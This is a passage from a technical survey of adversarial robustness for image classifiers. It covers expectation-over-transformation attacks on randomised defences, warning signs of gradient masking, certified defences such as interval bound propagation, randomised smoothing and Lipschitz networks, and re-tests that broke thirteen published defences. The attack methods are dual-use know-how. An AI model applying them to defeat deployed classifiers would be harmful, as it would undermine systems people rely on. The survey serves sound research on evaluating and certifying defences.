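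2. Draw r times from these probabilities, with repeats allowed.
3. Set every activation that was never drawn to zero.
4. Divide each of the others by its chance of surviving, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, so that its average over many runs stays the same.

With activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the chances of being kept are 87%, 76%, 59% and 34%. The smallest activation is usually dropped, but when it is kept, it is scaled up from 1 to about 2.9. Large activations mostly remain, so the method can work on a trained network without retraining. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3%.

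The technique that defeated both defences already existed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had developed expectation over transformation (EOT) to fool classifiers in the physical world, where the angle, the distance and the light keep changing. EOT looks for one altered input x′ that works on average over a whole distribution T of such transformations t, by maximising

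E[ log P(yₜ | t(x′)) ]  subject to  E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

Here E is the average over T, yₜ is the class the attacker wants and d measures how different the two inputs look after the same transformation. The best-known result was a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface pattern. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints and a turtle in two.

A randomised defence is also a distribution of transformations, except that the defender applies them. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

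∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ f(tᵢ(x))

The attacker takes fresh draws at every step and so cannot overfit to a fixed set. In their 3D experiments, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues averaged over batches of 40 draws, reusing up to 80% of each batch in the next step to save computation.

Averaging the gradient over many random draws helps the attacker find its sign. Suppose that the gradient component for one pixel is +1.2 in half of the draws and −0.8 in the other half. Its mean is 0.2, so raising the pixel raises the average loss. An attacker who uses one draw per step gets the wrong sign half the time. PGD moves each pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign alone, so the upward and downward steps cancel on average and extra steps do not help. The average of 40 draws is positive whenever at least 17 of them are +1.2, which happens about 87% of the time. It is zero about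 6% of the time and negative about 8%. Each step then moves the pixel in the right direction by nearly 80% of a full step on average. Ten draws give the right sign 62% of the time and the wrong one 17%, which is still enough to make progress over many steps.

The accuracy of such an average depends on the number of draws and how much the gradients vary, not on how many combinations exist, so the attacker doesn't have to try all 12,528. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack the classifier of Xie and colleagues, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. They made it output a chosen wrong class for every image tested, and its accuracy fell to 0%. Because a randomised classifier can give different answers to the same image, they ran it ten times on each image and counted an attack as successful only if it was wrong all ten times.

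Dhillon and colleagues had worked out that the best attack on their defence would follow the average gradient. Most of their tests took a single step, with gradients averaged over 100 draws. They also ran an iterative attack with 10 draws per step, which left 76.7% accuracy at a limit of 4 levels. An attack computed on the original, unpruned network left only 50.8%. They attributed the difference to the heavy computation and noise involved in iterative attacks on the pruned network.

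Athalye and colleagues also averaged 10 draws per step, yet they reduced accuracy to 9% at about the same limit and to 0% at 8 levels. Two other differences probably explain most of the gap. Dhillon and colleagues moved one level per step, so their attack at a limit of 4 levels had only four steps. The gradients were also numerically unstable, because the defence divides by each activation's chance of surviving, which can be very close to zero, and Athalye and colleagues had to fix this before their attack worked. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten, accuracy at 8 levels was below 10%.

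Some defences combined randomness with steps that have no gradient. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways of altering an image before classification. Cropping and rescaling, rounding the colours and JPEG compression were already familiar. The fourth, total variance minimisation, randomly discards half of the pixel values and rebuilds the simplest image that fits the rest. The fifth, image quilting, reassembles the picture from small patches of clean images, choosing at random among the closest matches in a database of a million. Guo and colleagues credited the strength of the last two to their randomness and lack of a gradient, and reported that their best defences stopped 60% of strong "gray-box" attacks.

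Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA against rounding and JPEG compression, and both together against total variance minimisation and quilting. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence at the smallest perturbation limit that Guo and colleagues had considered. It is less clear than in the other cases whether this attack respected the original threat model. Guo and colleagues assumed a gray-box attacker who knew the network's weights but not that there was a defence, though they also argued that such transformations would be hard to get around for an attacker who knew about them. Athalye and colleagues accept that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full information about the quilting process.

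Averaging gradients makes attacks slower. Dhillon and colleagues estimated that computing one gradient for 512 images, averaged over 1,000 draws, would take about six hours on eight graphics processors. Athalye and colleagues reject computing time as a measure of robustness. A model is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one, and a threat model should not limit the attacker to a few thousand steps. Random noise can support a proof of robustness, but none of these defences came with such a proof.

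### Five warning signs

Several of the original papers contained evidence that their attacks had failed for reasons other than the model's robustness. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of this. Most compare two attackers, one of whom has every option the other has and some more. A robust model may stop both, but the attacker with more options can always do at least as well as the other. If that attacker does worse, they are using their options badly.

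1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack searches the same perturbation set more thoroughly, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the one-step attack left 32.8% accuracy and the iterative one 62.9%. That comparison is not quite fair, because the iterative attack looked for the smallest change that worked and the one-step attack always used its full 10 levels.

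2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra information and run the black-box attack. Adversarial examples copied from another network reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the white-box attack in the original paper left 80%. The results of Dhillon and colleagues had the same pattern, with 50.8% after a copied attack and 76.7% after a direct one.

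3. Attacks with no limit on the change do not always succeed. As Mądry and colleagues pointed out, an attacker who can move every value by more than half of the range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then tell the pictures apart, so a working attack must be able to bring accuracy down at least to the level of guessing. The authors' own attack on Defense-GAN had no limit and still failed more than 95% of the time on the strongest model.

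4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. Trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit is a very inefficient search, since random changes mostly cancel out. If it succeeds where the gradient attack fails, adversarial examples exist and the gradient is not leading to them.

5. A larger limit does not bring more success. Every change allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so the success rate should never fall and should rise clearly when the limit grows a lot. If it stays flat well short of 100%, the attack is not using the extra room.

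Attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues ranked in the expected order. The iterative attack lowered accuracy more than the one-step attack, and both lowered it more than the strongest black-box attack, which used a separately trained copy of the network and left accuracy at 64.2%.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case of masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) later described a noise-based defence that showed none of the five signs but still lost its advantage when attacked with averaged gradients.

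## Certified defences and randomised smoothing, from 2018

Adversarial training had survived the re-tests of 2018, but nobody could say how robust the resulting networks were. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The training should use the worst perturbation of each image, but an attack such as PGD finds one that may not be the worst, so the developer minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the repeated proposing and breaking of defences as a cat-and-mouse game, which a growing number of researchers tried to escape by proving robustness instead of testing it.

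Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, connect this approach with robust optimisation, in which an engineer plans for the worst case in a set without assigning probabilities to the cases. A certificate shows that the model's label for an image is stable, not that it is correct. A model that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog can still receive a certificate for that label. Certified accuracy therefore does not count such images as successes.

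### Exact and conservative methods

An exact (or complete) method, such as the solver of Tjeng and colleagues, either proves that an image is safe or finds an adversarial example, and it does so for every image. A conservative method either proves that an image is safe or gives no answer, and it may give no answer for a safe image. Apart from rounding errors, neither kind certifies an unsafe image.

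Exact methods are slow because of the ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the attacker's changes could push the input of each of 100 ReLUs to either side of zero, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Good solvers skip most of them, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had handled a network with more than about 100,000 activations. Even at that size, the developers had to train the network in a way that limited what it could learn.

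### Interval bound propagation

One of the simplest conservative methods is interval bound propagation, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) credits to Gowal and colleagues. It replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it, and works out the ranges layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, and the layer computes Wz + b, then the outputs have

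midpoint μ′ = Wμ + b and half-width r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of each range. At the last layer, the method looks for the smallest possible lead of the correct class over each of the others. If every lead is positive, the image is safe.

As an example, a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) from pixel values x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1. Before the ReLU, the range of possible values has midpoint 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4 and half-width 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it runs from −0.1 to 0.9. After the ReLU, it runs from 0 to 0.9, which is exact for this one neuron.

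The method's bounds become too loose when it combines neurons. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) from the same two pixels, which gives a range of 0.5 to 1.1, and the lead of the correct class is the second neuron's output minus the first's. Interval bound propagation puts the smallest lead at 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and gives no certificate. But the first neuron reaches 0.9 only when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1, and the second falls to 0.5 only when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, so no single image produces both values. The true lead never drops below 0.2, so the image is safe even though the method fails to certify it.

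This slack builds up over many layers, so developers train the network to keep its ranges narrow. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all recent leading methods for such training are based on interval bound propagation. However, networks trained to be easy to certify tend to be less accurate. In 2018, Wong and colleagues trained networks against bounds from convex optimisation and found that the training often drove many weights to exactly zero.

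### The smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It takes any base classifier f and builds a new classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The Gaussian noise ε changes every pixel value independently by a random amount with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.25, a typical change is about 64 levels out of 255, which makes the picture look very grainy.

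The noise is much larger than the changes the proof covers. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 size of about 97, while the attacker's change might have a size of 0.5. Noisy copies of the original image and of the altered one therefore come from almost the same distribution, so f cannot label the two groups very differently.

Several researchers had tried similar ideas without a proof. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first proof, using inequalities from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much any one person's data can affect a published result. They used their method, PixelDP, to train the first ImageNet classifier with certified robustness. Li and colleagues then proved a stronger bound using information theory. Both bounds were loose, so the smoothed classifier was always more robust than they guaranteed. Cohen and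 colleagues found the best possible bound for Gaussian noise.

### Deriving the certified radius

Suppose first that there are only two classes, and that f gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability p_A, which is more than a half. An attacker moves the image from x to x + δ. The smoothed classifier still answers A if f gives that label to more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. The proof uses only p_A, so it has to hold for the worst f with that p_A.

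1. For any point z, compare its probability density under the noise around x + δ with its density under the noise around x. The ratio is exp(δ·z/σ² + a constant). It rises steadily in the direction of δ and stays the same at right angles to it.
2. The worst f must give label A to a share p_A of the noise around x, but to as little as possible of the noise around x + δ. It does this by using label A where the ratio is lowest, which is as far back as possible from the direction of the attack. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests.
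3. The points labelled A therefore fill everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The worst case is a linear classifier.
4. Measured along δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(t) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. To have a share p_A behind it, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.
5. The attacker's move brings the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, the ℓ2 size of δ. The probability of A falls to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ), which stays above a half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

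With more than two classes, let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, B. The worst f also places label B as far forward as possible in the direction of the attack, so the probability of B rises to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ ). Class A stays ahead until the two probabilities meet, which happens at

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

For example, suppose σ is 0.25 and f labels 80% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.125 × 2.12, or about 0.27. At that distance, the worst-case f labels 41% of the noisy copies "cat" and 41% "dog".

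The formula holds for a network of any size or design. It also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, which matters because nobody can compute the exact values for a neural network.

A second theorem by Cohen and colleagues shows that the ℓ2 ball of radius R is the largest set of perturbations for which p_A and p_B alone can guarantee the smoothed label. For any δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed label changes, such as the linear classifier from the proof. A larger guarantee therefore requires more information about f.

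A smoothed classifier can remain robust outside the certified ball. Cohen and colleagues constructed a base classifier whose smoothed label never changes, however far the input moves, although the radius certified by the formula can be made arbitrarily close to zero. A two-class linear classifier, which smoothing leaves unchanged, always fails just outside the ball.

### Estimating the radius by sampling

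In practice, the defender estimates the probabilities by running the base classifier on many noisy copies of the input. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues has five steps.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess at A.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with a probability of at most α. The experiments use α = 0.001.
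4. If the lower bound is above a half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound).
5. Otherwise abstain, which means returning no label and no radius.

The second step needs new copies because a label may have come first in the small sample by chance, and counting those copies again would exaggerate p_A. The fourth step assigns all the remaining probability to a single runner-up, so p_B is 1 − p_A. In the cat and dog example, this would reduce the radius from 0.27 to 0.21. Cohen and colleagues found that the reduction is usually small, because one class tends to get most of the remaining probability.

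If σ is 0.25 and all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993, because a smaller p_A would give 100,000 matching labels less than 0.1% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, so the radius is 0.25 × 3.81, or about 0.95. If 99% of the copies agree, the lower bound is 0.989 and the radius is 0.57.

| Copies with the top label | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
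|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99993 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.989 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.897 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.595 | 0.06 |
| 50% | Below 0.5 | Abstains |

The first row shows the largest radius any image can get with 100,000 copies and this error rate, which is 3.81σ however robust the classifier is. With 10,000 copies the maximum is 3.20σ, so ten times the computation raises it by only 19%.

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 test images this way would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrating those predictions so that the certified radii hold with high probability.

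A defender who only needs a label can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. The prediction procedure abstains if the top label's lead could be due to chance. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

The certificate covers the ideal classifier g, which uses the exact class probabilities, and not the sampling procedure that estimates them. An attacker can exploit this gap with a change just smaller than R that makes the top two classes almost equally likely. The label of g stays the same, but the sampling procedure will often abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead.

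### The first results on ImageNet

An ordinary network classifies noisy images poorly because it was not trained on them. Cohen and colleagues therefore followed Lecuyer and colleagues in training the base classifier on noisy images, with the same σ as the smoothed classifier. They certified 500 ImageNet images. The table gives the best result at each radius, with the accuracy of the same smoothed classifier on unaltered images.

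| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The summary table in the original paper lists the 19% beside σ = 0.50 and a standard accuracy of 57%, which looks like a mistake. The largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.50 is 1.91, so no picture can be certified at 2.0. The paper's detailed results for that radius show 0% at σ = 0.50 and 19% at σ = 1.00.

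More noise allows certification at larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. The classifier with σ = 1.00 could certify some images at radius 3.0, but at radius 0.5 it certified only 38% of images, compared with 49% for the classifier with σ = 0.25.

These radii are small. A change of size 1.0 can move a single value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, it moves each value by less than one level. Cohen and colleagues proved that doubling the height and width of an image can double the certified radius, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. But doubling the height and width also doubles the ℓ2 size of an attack that changes every value by a fixed amount.

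The percentages have two sources of statistical error. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects for this, lowering the 49% to about 48% with 99.9% confidence. Testing on a sample of 500 pictures adds a larger error, of about 4 points either way.

Even so, 49% was a large advance. PixelDP had certified 16% at the same radius, and no other kind of certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. On smaller images, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the strongest earlier method, from Wong and colleagues. Smoothing did better at every radius with a large network, and at all but the smallest radii with the same small network.

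### Diffusion denoisers

Because the theorem holds for any base classifier, researchers can certify more images by finding one that classifies noisy images more accurately. In 2020, Salman and colleagues put a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, so the classifier needed no special training. The quality of their denoiser limited the method, which certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

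Diffusion models provided a much better denoiser. These image generators learn by removing Gaussian noise of many strengths from pictures, which is almost exactly what smoothing requires. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a publicly available diffusion model with a publicly available classifier without training either further. For each noisy copy, the method finds the diffusion stage with the same amount of noise, uses the diffusion model to estimate the clean picture, and classifies the estimate. It certified 71.1% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method, and had a standard accuracy of 82.8%.

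A diffusion model normally generates a picture in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues used a single step, which was faster and gave more accurate labels. They suspect further steps lose information about the original picture, because each one adds a little new noise.

PixelDefend had also cleaned images with a generative model before classifying them, and its robustness largely disappeared once attackers found a usable gradient. A better gradient does not help against diffusion denoising inside the certified radius, because the proof holds for any base classifier f, and here f is the denoiser and the classifier together.

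The improvement was smaller at larger radii, and at 3.0 the method certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for an earlier method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, later reported 53% at radius 1.5, where the best previous result they knew of was 36%. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, traced some of the remaining errors to the single denoising step. When the denoising model estimates the noise incorrectly, it produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They searched for the noise that caused the worst such errors, much as PGD searches for adversarial examples, and trained the classifier on the results.

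Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest certified accuracies of these studies, but they measured them on only 100 ImageNet images, so the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. On the same 100, their method beat a fine-tuned version of Carlini and colleagues' method by one to seven images, depending on the radius.

### Networks with a limited slope

The main alternative for ℓ2 certificates is to build a network whose output cannot change quickly. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names this approach and smoothing as the current leaders. A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than L × r. If a network's scores have this property, the label is safe within

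R = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

With L = 1 and scores of 5.0 and 4.6, the radius is about 0.28. The calculation takes one pass through the network and no noise, and the result holds with certainty rather than with high probability.

It is hard to find a small L. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but for 20 layers with a constant of 2 each, that bound is over a million. Designers therefore give every layer a constant of 1, often by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. They must also train the network to produce large gaps between the scores, because with small gaps the certificates are valid but the certified radius is close to zero.

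Such networks used to be small and did badly on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found an efficient way to keep the matrices orthogonal during training and replaced the usual convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image. They scaled the design to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic training images, a version with 512 million parameters reached a certified accuracy of 81.7% at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. On ImageNet, the largest version reached 41.2% at that radius and 22.4% at radius 1.0.

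| ImageNet, ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 16% | – | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | – | – | 53% | – | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |
| Hu and colleagues, no sampling | – | 22.4% | – | – | – |

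At radius 1.0, smoothing with a diffusion model certifies more than twice as many images as the best Lipschitz network. Hu and colleagues argue that the comparison should not rest on accuracy alone. They consider even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate unacceptable where security is critical, and point out that smoothing takes so much computation that most tests have used 1,000 images or fewer. The Lipschitz approach does not extend directly to transformers, the design behind language models and many recent image models, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built substitutes for these layers, but as of October 2026 Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

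### The gap to empirical robustness

The most common test of empirical robustness uses CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, and methods based on interval bounds are a natural choice for this setting. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists results for several of these methods. SABR and STAPS are training methods that build on interval bound propagation.

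| Training method | ℓ∞ bound | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| Interval bound propagation | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |

At 8/255, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are almost equal, so the true robust accuracy of these networks is known to within half a point, and a better proof could not raise it. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, from 2017, kept 45.8% accuracy under attack at the same bound and 87.3% on clean images. The certified networks are therefore about 10 points less accurate under attack and at least 35 points less accurate on clean images. Adversarially trained networks have improved since 2017, so the gap to the best of them is probably wider.

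Smoothing can also give ℓ∞ certificates, because a limit on the change to each pixel value implies a limit on the ℓ2 size of the whole change. If no pixel value in a CIFAR-10 picture changes by more than 2/255, the ℓ2 size of the change is at most about 0.43. A fine-tuned version of the diffusion method of Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so at least 65.5% are also safe at 2/255 in ℓ∞. This is slightly better than STAPS, and the classifier's clean accuracy was 91.2%. However, the method relied on models trained on much more data, and its certificates hold with high probability rather than certainty.

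The conversion works badly for larger bounds and larger pictures. At 8/255, a CIFAR-10 picture requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues certified at most 14% of pictures even at a radius of 1.5. An ImageNet picture requires a radius of about 12.2. Since 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes smoothing as still able to certify predictions only against small attacks, with some loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

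## Adaptive tests by defence authors and why they fell short, 2019–2024

In February 2019, researchers who had built defences and researchers who had broken them published joint advice on testing. Nicolas Papernot had proposed defensive distillation, Nicholas Carlini had defeated it, and both signed the guide by Carlini and colleagues. Its central demand was that authors who finish a defence should switch sides and try as hard as they can to break it. A checklist of common mistakes followed, with advice such as this:

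- Run the attack until it stops improving. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack had too few.
- Include an attack that needs no gradients and one that uses only the predicted label. If either beats the gradient attack, the defence is probably masking its gradients.
- Use attacks that differ from each other. Several close relatives of PGD will tend to fail together.
- Remove the defensive parts and attack what is left. If the attack still fails, something is wrong with the attack.
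- Try any newly invented attack on a defence that is already known to be weak.
- Credit earlier defences only with the accuracy they kept under the best published attack. If a paper claimed 99% and a later attack left 80%, the figure to compare with is 80%.
- Release the code and the trained model.

Carlini and colleagues included each item on the list because it would have exposed the flaw in several published evaluations. They also warned against working through the list mechanically. A worthless defence could satisfy every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences known, failed to meet some items.

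### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined whether defences had improved as adaptive testing became more common. By their account, the share of defences that authors tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each to illustrate a different idea, so the sample was not random. They circumvented all thirteen, each within its own threat model, using only techniques already in the literature.

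In their case-by-case accounts of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues note that two of the original papers contained no adaptive analysis and a third had no explicit one, so "nearly all" slightly overstates how many did. Most of the others included an attack designed to defeat the defence, but those attacks fell short.

The table gives some of the results for CIFAR-10. The limit was about 8 levels out of 255 in every row except the second, where it was about 2.5.

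| Defence | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy after the re-test | Main fault in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Relied on gradients that were valid only very close to the image |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps, and too small |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Numerically unstable gradients |
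| New training loss (Max-Mahalanobis) | 24% | Under 0.5% | Attack loss unsuited to the new model |
| Classifier checked by one detector per class | 30% | 11% | Attack loss did not track success |
| The same detectors used as the classifier | 55% | 37% | Attack loss did not track success |

One recurring mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, with little change. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a worthless defence that stops it, so surviving an old attack is only a sanity check. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (2019) is an example. It proposes a detector that accepts an image only if the prediction is stable under random noise but can still be changed by a short gradient attack. Natural images usually pass both checks. To test the detector, the paper combined four goals into one loss and used BPDA, a gradient substitution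 method from 2018, for the two terms that had no usable gradient. BPDA needs a close smooth substitute for each such term, and these two had none.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced the attack with a much simpler one. They made an adversarial example that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original image for a point that passed both checks. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

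Other authors attacked only part of their system. One defence filtered each image with a Fourier-type transform before classifying it, to stop attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. Its authors built adversarial examples against the classifier alone and then passed them through the filter, which removed their effect. They reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels, although changing 25 is enough to alter which digit a person sees. The filter was differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked the filter and classifier together. Their median attack needed to change 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

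Sometimes the attack was suitable but the authors stopped it too early. The diverse ensemble's developers ran PGD and two close variants of it for 10 steps each. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack reduced it to 0%.

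### k-winners-take-all

Xiao and colleagues designed the k-winners-take-all defence to make gradients useless, an approach that Athalye and colleagues had called a fundamental flaw two years before. The defence replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. The strongest version kept 10% of the outputs.

Suppose a layer has ten outputs and the function keeps only the largest. If the top two are 2.00 and 1.99, the function passes on the first and sets the second to zero. If a slight change to the image raises the second to 2.01, the function passes on that one and zeroes the first, so the next layer receives a quite different input. The gradient does not reflect this possible switch, because it is zero for any output the function has zeroed.

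Xiao and colleagues tested the network with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples generated on a separately trained network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Such examples are often weak because two networks with the same design can learn different internal features. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They plotted the loss around an image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes to the image of less than 0.1%.

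Such jumps average out to a slope over a wide enough region. At each step, Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the average gradient from 20,000 copies of the image, each with random noise whose standard deviation equalled the full 8-level limit. Similar averaging defeats randomised defences, although nothing in this network is random. After 100 steps, or two million noisy copies per image, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary version, down from 13.1%, and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

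Adversarial training alone leaves a CIFAR-10 network with over 40% accuracy at this limit, so adding k-winners-take-all removed nearly all of the benefit. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was too weak. Several of the thirteen papers claimed that combining their defence with adversarial training worked better than either alone, but Tramèr and colleagues often found the combination worse than adversarial training alone. This was also true of ME-Net, a randomised defence.

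### One detector per class

Tramèr and colleagues expected the defence by Yin and colleagues to withstand their attacks. It was simple, its components showed no sign of masked gradients, and Yin and colleagues had designed an attack for it. In this defence, an ordinary classifier first assigns the image to a class. A separate, adversarially trained detector for that class then scores the image, and the system rejects it if the score is below a threshold.

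The authors' attack first changed the classifier's answer to any wrong class. It then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors, even though only the detector for the class that the classifier named can reject the image. For example, the attack might make the classifier call a cat a dog when the dog detector gives −3, the truck detector gives 1 and the threshold is 0. The attack then raises the truck score because it is the highest. Pushing that score to 4 improves the attack's loss, but the dog detector still rejects the image. Raising the dog score from −3 to 0.5 would beat the defence, but it would not change the loss, because the truck score would still be the highest.

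Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target class t and maximised

z_t − max_{i≠t} z_i until it reaches a small margin κ, and then h_t

where z_i is the classifier's score for class i and h_t is the score from the detector for class t. They ran this for 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the threshold set to reject 5% of natural images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

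Yin and colleagues also proposed a version with no separate classifier, in which the detector with the highest score decides the label. Their attack again maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, which can rise without changing the label if the correct class's score rises too. A targeted attack reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

These last two figures are still upper bounds, but Tramèr and colleagues doubted that they could go much lower, because doubling the steps and restarting ten times gained only one more point. They also took it as evidence for the defence that attacks on the detectors produced recognisable pictures of the target class, as attacks on other robust models do. A defence from 2024 showed that this kind of evidence can be very weak.

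### Ensemble everything everywhere

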